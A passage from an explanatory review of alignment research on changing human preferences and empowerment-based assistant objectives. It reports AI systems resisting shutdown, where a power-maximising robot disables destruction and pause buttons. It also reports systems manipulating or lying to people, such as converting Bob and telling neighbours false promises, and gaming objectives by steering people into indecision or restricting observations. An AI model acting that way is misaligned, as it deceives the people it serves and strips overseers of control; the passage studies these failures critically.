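- The person's preferences must stay close to where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for teaching software, a human tutor.
- The factual errors behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
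- The less certain the system is of what someone wants, the more it should favour keeping their options open.

These limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Converting Bob means filling his head with false beliefs, which the rule on factual errors forbids, but a system can nudge Diana off the couch without misleading her. The unanimous rule couldn't distinguish the two cases because truth and falsehood didn't appear in the rewards. Bob's case also shows why the limits must be used together. Once converted, he would look back with satisfaction, so the rule about the person's final view alone would let the system convert him.

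Derek's case is harder because he regrets either choice. If the assistant makes him a poet, he wishes it hadn't. If it leaves him alone, he stays ambitious and wishes it had pushed him. A strict limit on regret rules out both choices, and a limit loose enough to allow both leaves the decision to some other rule.

The limit on influence also doesn't quite do what the paper intends. Let Δ(t) be the distance between a person's expected preferences at step t under the system and under the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* requires

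Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B over the whole period.

The first condition limits how far a person's preferences can ever move, however slowly, because Δ(t) measures the whole gap that has opened up by step t. It is supposed to limit how *fast* they change. The second condition adds up the gap at every step, including steps at which nothing changes, so a lasting improvement would use up far more of the budget B than a passing craze. If a pupil came to like algebra 0.2 more than the baseline predicts, and still did fifty lessons later, that one change would have used up 10 units.

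These faults look fixable, since the designers could measure the change in Δ from one step to the next. Choosing the baseline is harder. The researchers acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline suits cases of manipulation but not cases of addiction or violence, where the person's existing path is the problem. They also leave open how to measure conflict and regret and where to set the limits, and they report no experiments. The limits are meant to reflect people's wishes about how they may be changed, but the researchers derived them from psychology and from known failures of AI systems, and they don't claim that these five are the only correct ones.

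### People who are still finding out what they like

People's choices can change without their wants changing. A listener may not know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they try it. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) studied what a system can infer from someone who is still learning what they like.

In their smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, each of which produces an apple or a banana. If the fruit is random and the person already knows this, they have no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. But if the person is still learning what the actions do, the fruit they get affects what they choose next. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and the learner values an untried action at 0 and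 is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The learner tries A and gets an apple. An apple-lover now values A at 1 and repeats it with probability 0.73, while a banana-lover values it at −1 and repeats it with probability 0.27. If the learner does repeat A, a system that started at 50 percent becomes 73 percent confident that they prefer apples.

Giles and Chan also simulated people in a five-by-five grid with two rewarding squares, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4. This gives 25 possible reward functions, so a system with no information gives the true one a probability of 4 percent. When the person was learning but the system assumed they weren't, that probability barely rose after 181 demonstrations. The system did much better if it assumed some learning, even when it got the details wrong. For one type of learner, it gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 percent under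 most of the settings it could assume. Learners revealed more about their reward function than experienced demonstrators when both chose unreliably, but less when both chose reliably.

All the demonstrators were programs with fixed reward functions, so the method explains only *apparent* changes in what someone wants. A system that used it on Bob might conclude that he had always liked conspiracy theories and had just needed to try some. Before the inference starts, someone still has to settle the original question of whether to count his conversion as a discovery or a corruption.

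### Empowerment

Some researchers propose protecting people's ability to choose instead of learning what they want. The central idea is *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's choices can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as the largest amount of information that someone's actions can carry about later states of the world. If each of a person's k possible actions reliably leads to a different outcome, their empowerment is log₂ k bits.

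Suppose Ruth is standing in a hall with four doors.

- If each door leads to a different room, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.
- If two of the doors are locked, she has 1 bit.
- If all four doors lead to the same room, she has 0 bits, although she can still choose any door.
- If every door leads to a random room, she also has 0 bits, because her choice makes no difference to where she ends up.

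A system that values a person's empowerment doesn't need to know which room she prefers, and if her preference changes, she can still go to a different room. The system also has a reason to be careful with her grandmother's bowl, even if it doesn't know she loves it, because breaking the bowl would take away her choice between keeping it whole and breaking it later.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, turned this into a training objective. Their *effective empowerment* depends on how a person actually chooses, not on the largest influence they could have. At each step, it measures the mutual information I between the person's action a_H and a later state s⁺, given the current state s, and it adds up these amounts with a discount:

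E[ Σ γᵗ I(a_H,ₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it penalises people with settled preferences. If Ruth uses the four doors equally often, her effective empowerment is 2 bits. If she goes to the kitchen 97 percent of the time and to each of the other rooms 1 percent of the time, it is only 0.24 bits, though all four doors are still open to her. An assistant could raise the score by steering her into situations where she is undecided. Mitelut and colleagues worried about the opposite incentive, for systems to make people more predictable.

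Myers and colleagues prove that empowerment has some connection to what people want. Let J be the average reward a person gets across all the goals they might have. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the system looks far enough ahead, then

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) · J.

More empowerment therefore raises the minimum possible value of J. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that a person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states. It doesn't guarantee anything for a particular person, because the assistant may obstruct that person's goal.

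### Assistants trained this way

Myers and colleagues tested their method on a grid where an assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, it did about as well as an older empowerment method. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. They then tested it in Overcooked with a program that imitated human players.

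| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the player put an onion in a pot, then add its own to the same pot. It did this even when another pot was nearly full, because helping with the player's pot gave the player's action more effect. This deference is appealing, although filling the nearly full pot might have been quicker.

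The assistant that inferred the player's reward did no better than a random assistant in two kitchens and far worse in the third, so it had evidently failed to learn anything useful. Beating it therefore doesn't show that a method would beat an assistant with well-learned utilities.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models that suggest code. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the program, so an assistant might as well do it. The assistant should stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. To find that point, the researchers had a language model estimate how predictable each continuation was in existing programs. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. If the threshold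 is 0.8 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

They first tested this with a language model as the programmer, on 554 competition problems. It solved more of them with the new assistants than with any of the alternatives, and in one case more than twice as many as with the next best. Then 18 people worked on a problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was a new assistant, and the other was the same model without the extra training, with its suggestions cut off at 20 tokens (fragments of words).

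| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained, with short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted less and presumed less. But its suggestions were also about half as long, and the study didn't compare it with an untrained assistant whose suggestions were equally short, so brevity may explain part of the difference. Participants still rejected more than nine in ten suggestions. The training rewarded the assistant for finishing predictable text, without measuring how much control people had over their programs. Finishing predictable text is a proxy for empowerment, which Ellis and colleagues describe as itself a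 proxy for the person's reward.

### Counting the goals within reach

Having many options is not the same as being able to use them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore count the goals that a person could actually attain. Their system has a list of goals the person *might* have and forms no belief about which one they do have. If V(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, their power in bits is

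W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all the possible goals g.

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, so that reliable options count for more. Two goals that the person is certain to attain give log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Four goals that the person has a 50 percent chance of attaining each give a total of log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

This answers the objection that more options can burden people. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 2 values their preferred option at 1 and the others at 0. As the menu gets longer, they become less likely to pick the option they prefer.

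| Options on the menu | Ordinary empowerment, in bits | Chance of picking the preferred option | Heitzig and Potham's measure, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 5.64 | 13% | −0.22 |

A system that maximises ordinary empowerment always offers more options. Heitzig and Potham's system offers about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1) options, which is six for this person but would be two if β were 1 and nineteen if β were 3. Because the number depends on β, the system needs a good estimate of how reliably people choose, much like systems that learn utilities.

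The researchers tested the objective in a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door that the person could not open. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps, and an assistant rewarded for its own work would have no reason to step aside. But the grid was very simple, with one person, one door and no way for the robot to gain by misleading anyone.

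*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar objective from axioms and works out how a system following it would behave. Some of the predictions are encouraging. Such a system would make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what a command will do. It would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and slightly prefers to get things done sooner. If the system obeys at once, the discounted chance that the person gets what they want is 0.89. Asking once for confirmation raises it to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it a little, because it takes longer and gives the person another chance to make a mistake.

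### Where protecting choice goes wrong

People often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the couple's empowerment could have a reason to obstruct them. The same goes for marrying, taking a vow or devoting a life to poetry. Such an assistant would not push Derek into writing, but if he chose to write, it might keep steering him back to careers that left him more options.

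An assistant can also empower one person at another's expense. Yang and colleagues built their grids to measure this. One objective they gave their assistants was to increase the user's control, which leaves out the bystander's freedom, as does helping the user reach a goal.

Heitzig and Potham include everybody in the objective and give the most weight to those with the least power. If I is each person's power in bits, the group's total is

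P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all the people.

With ξ at 1, two people who have 1 bit each give a total of 0. If the system takes away one person's last choice and gives the other 10 bits, or more than a thousand options, the total falls slightly below 0. No gain to the second person can therefore outweigh the first person's loss, but large gains to two other people can. Protecting one person's last choice against the interests of a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

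Another difficulty is that the power objective can give a robot a reason to resist being switched off. In an assistance game, a robot that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to let them stop it. Under the power objective, a robot that helps people attain their goals counts its own absence as a loss of human power, so the more useful it is, the more reason it has to resist. Heitzig and Potham prove, for a simple model, that such a robot will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that would destroy it. It may even disable the pause button if people rely on the robot heavily enough.

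The objective can also reward manipulation. Suppose a fallen tree blocks a road, and two neighbours could clear it together but not alone. Each expects the other to stay at home. If the robot tells each of them that the other has promised to come, both turn up and clear the road, so the lie has increased their power. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to create false beliefs about other people's behaviour in situations like this. They suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what is true. But they also think it unclear whether such lies are undesirable, since the system would lie only when doing so increased human power as the objective measures it. They are then judging the lies by the same objective that led the system to tell them, much as the converted Bob judges his conversion by the standard it gave him.

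### What each side concedes

Carroll and colleagues looked for the right way to serve changing wants and concluded that there may not be one. They remain cautiously hopeful because people manage, without a theory, to help friends and children whose wants are changing. *Constructive Alignment*, by contrast, proposes in its fifth limit that a system fall back on empowerment when it can't tell what someone wants.

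Defenders of empowerment also acknowledge its problems. Myers and colleagues say that their objective may conflict with a person's own goals, and that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might game it. None of their tests involved real people. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing what anyone wants, but their system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one. They warn that training could produce a convenient but wrong model, such as one that overstates people's power, and they ask independent researchers to attack the whole approach.

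One assistant could combine the two approaches by pursuing what a person wants when the evidence is good and protecting their options when it isn't. *Constructive Alignment* proposes this but doesn't specify how uncertain the system must be before it switches. The threshold would matter a great deal for Bob, because his wants will be unusually easy to predict just after a system has converted him, and the system would treat that as a reason to stop protecting his options.
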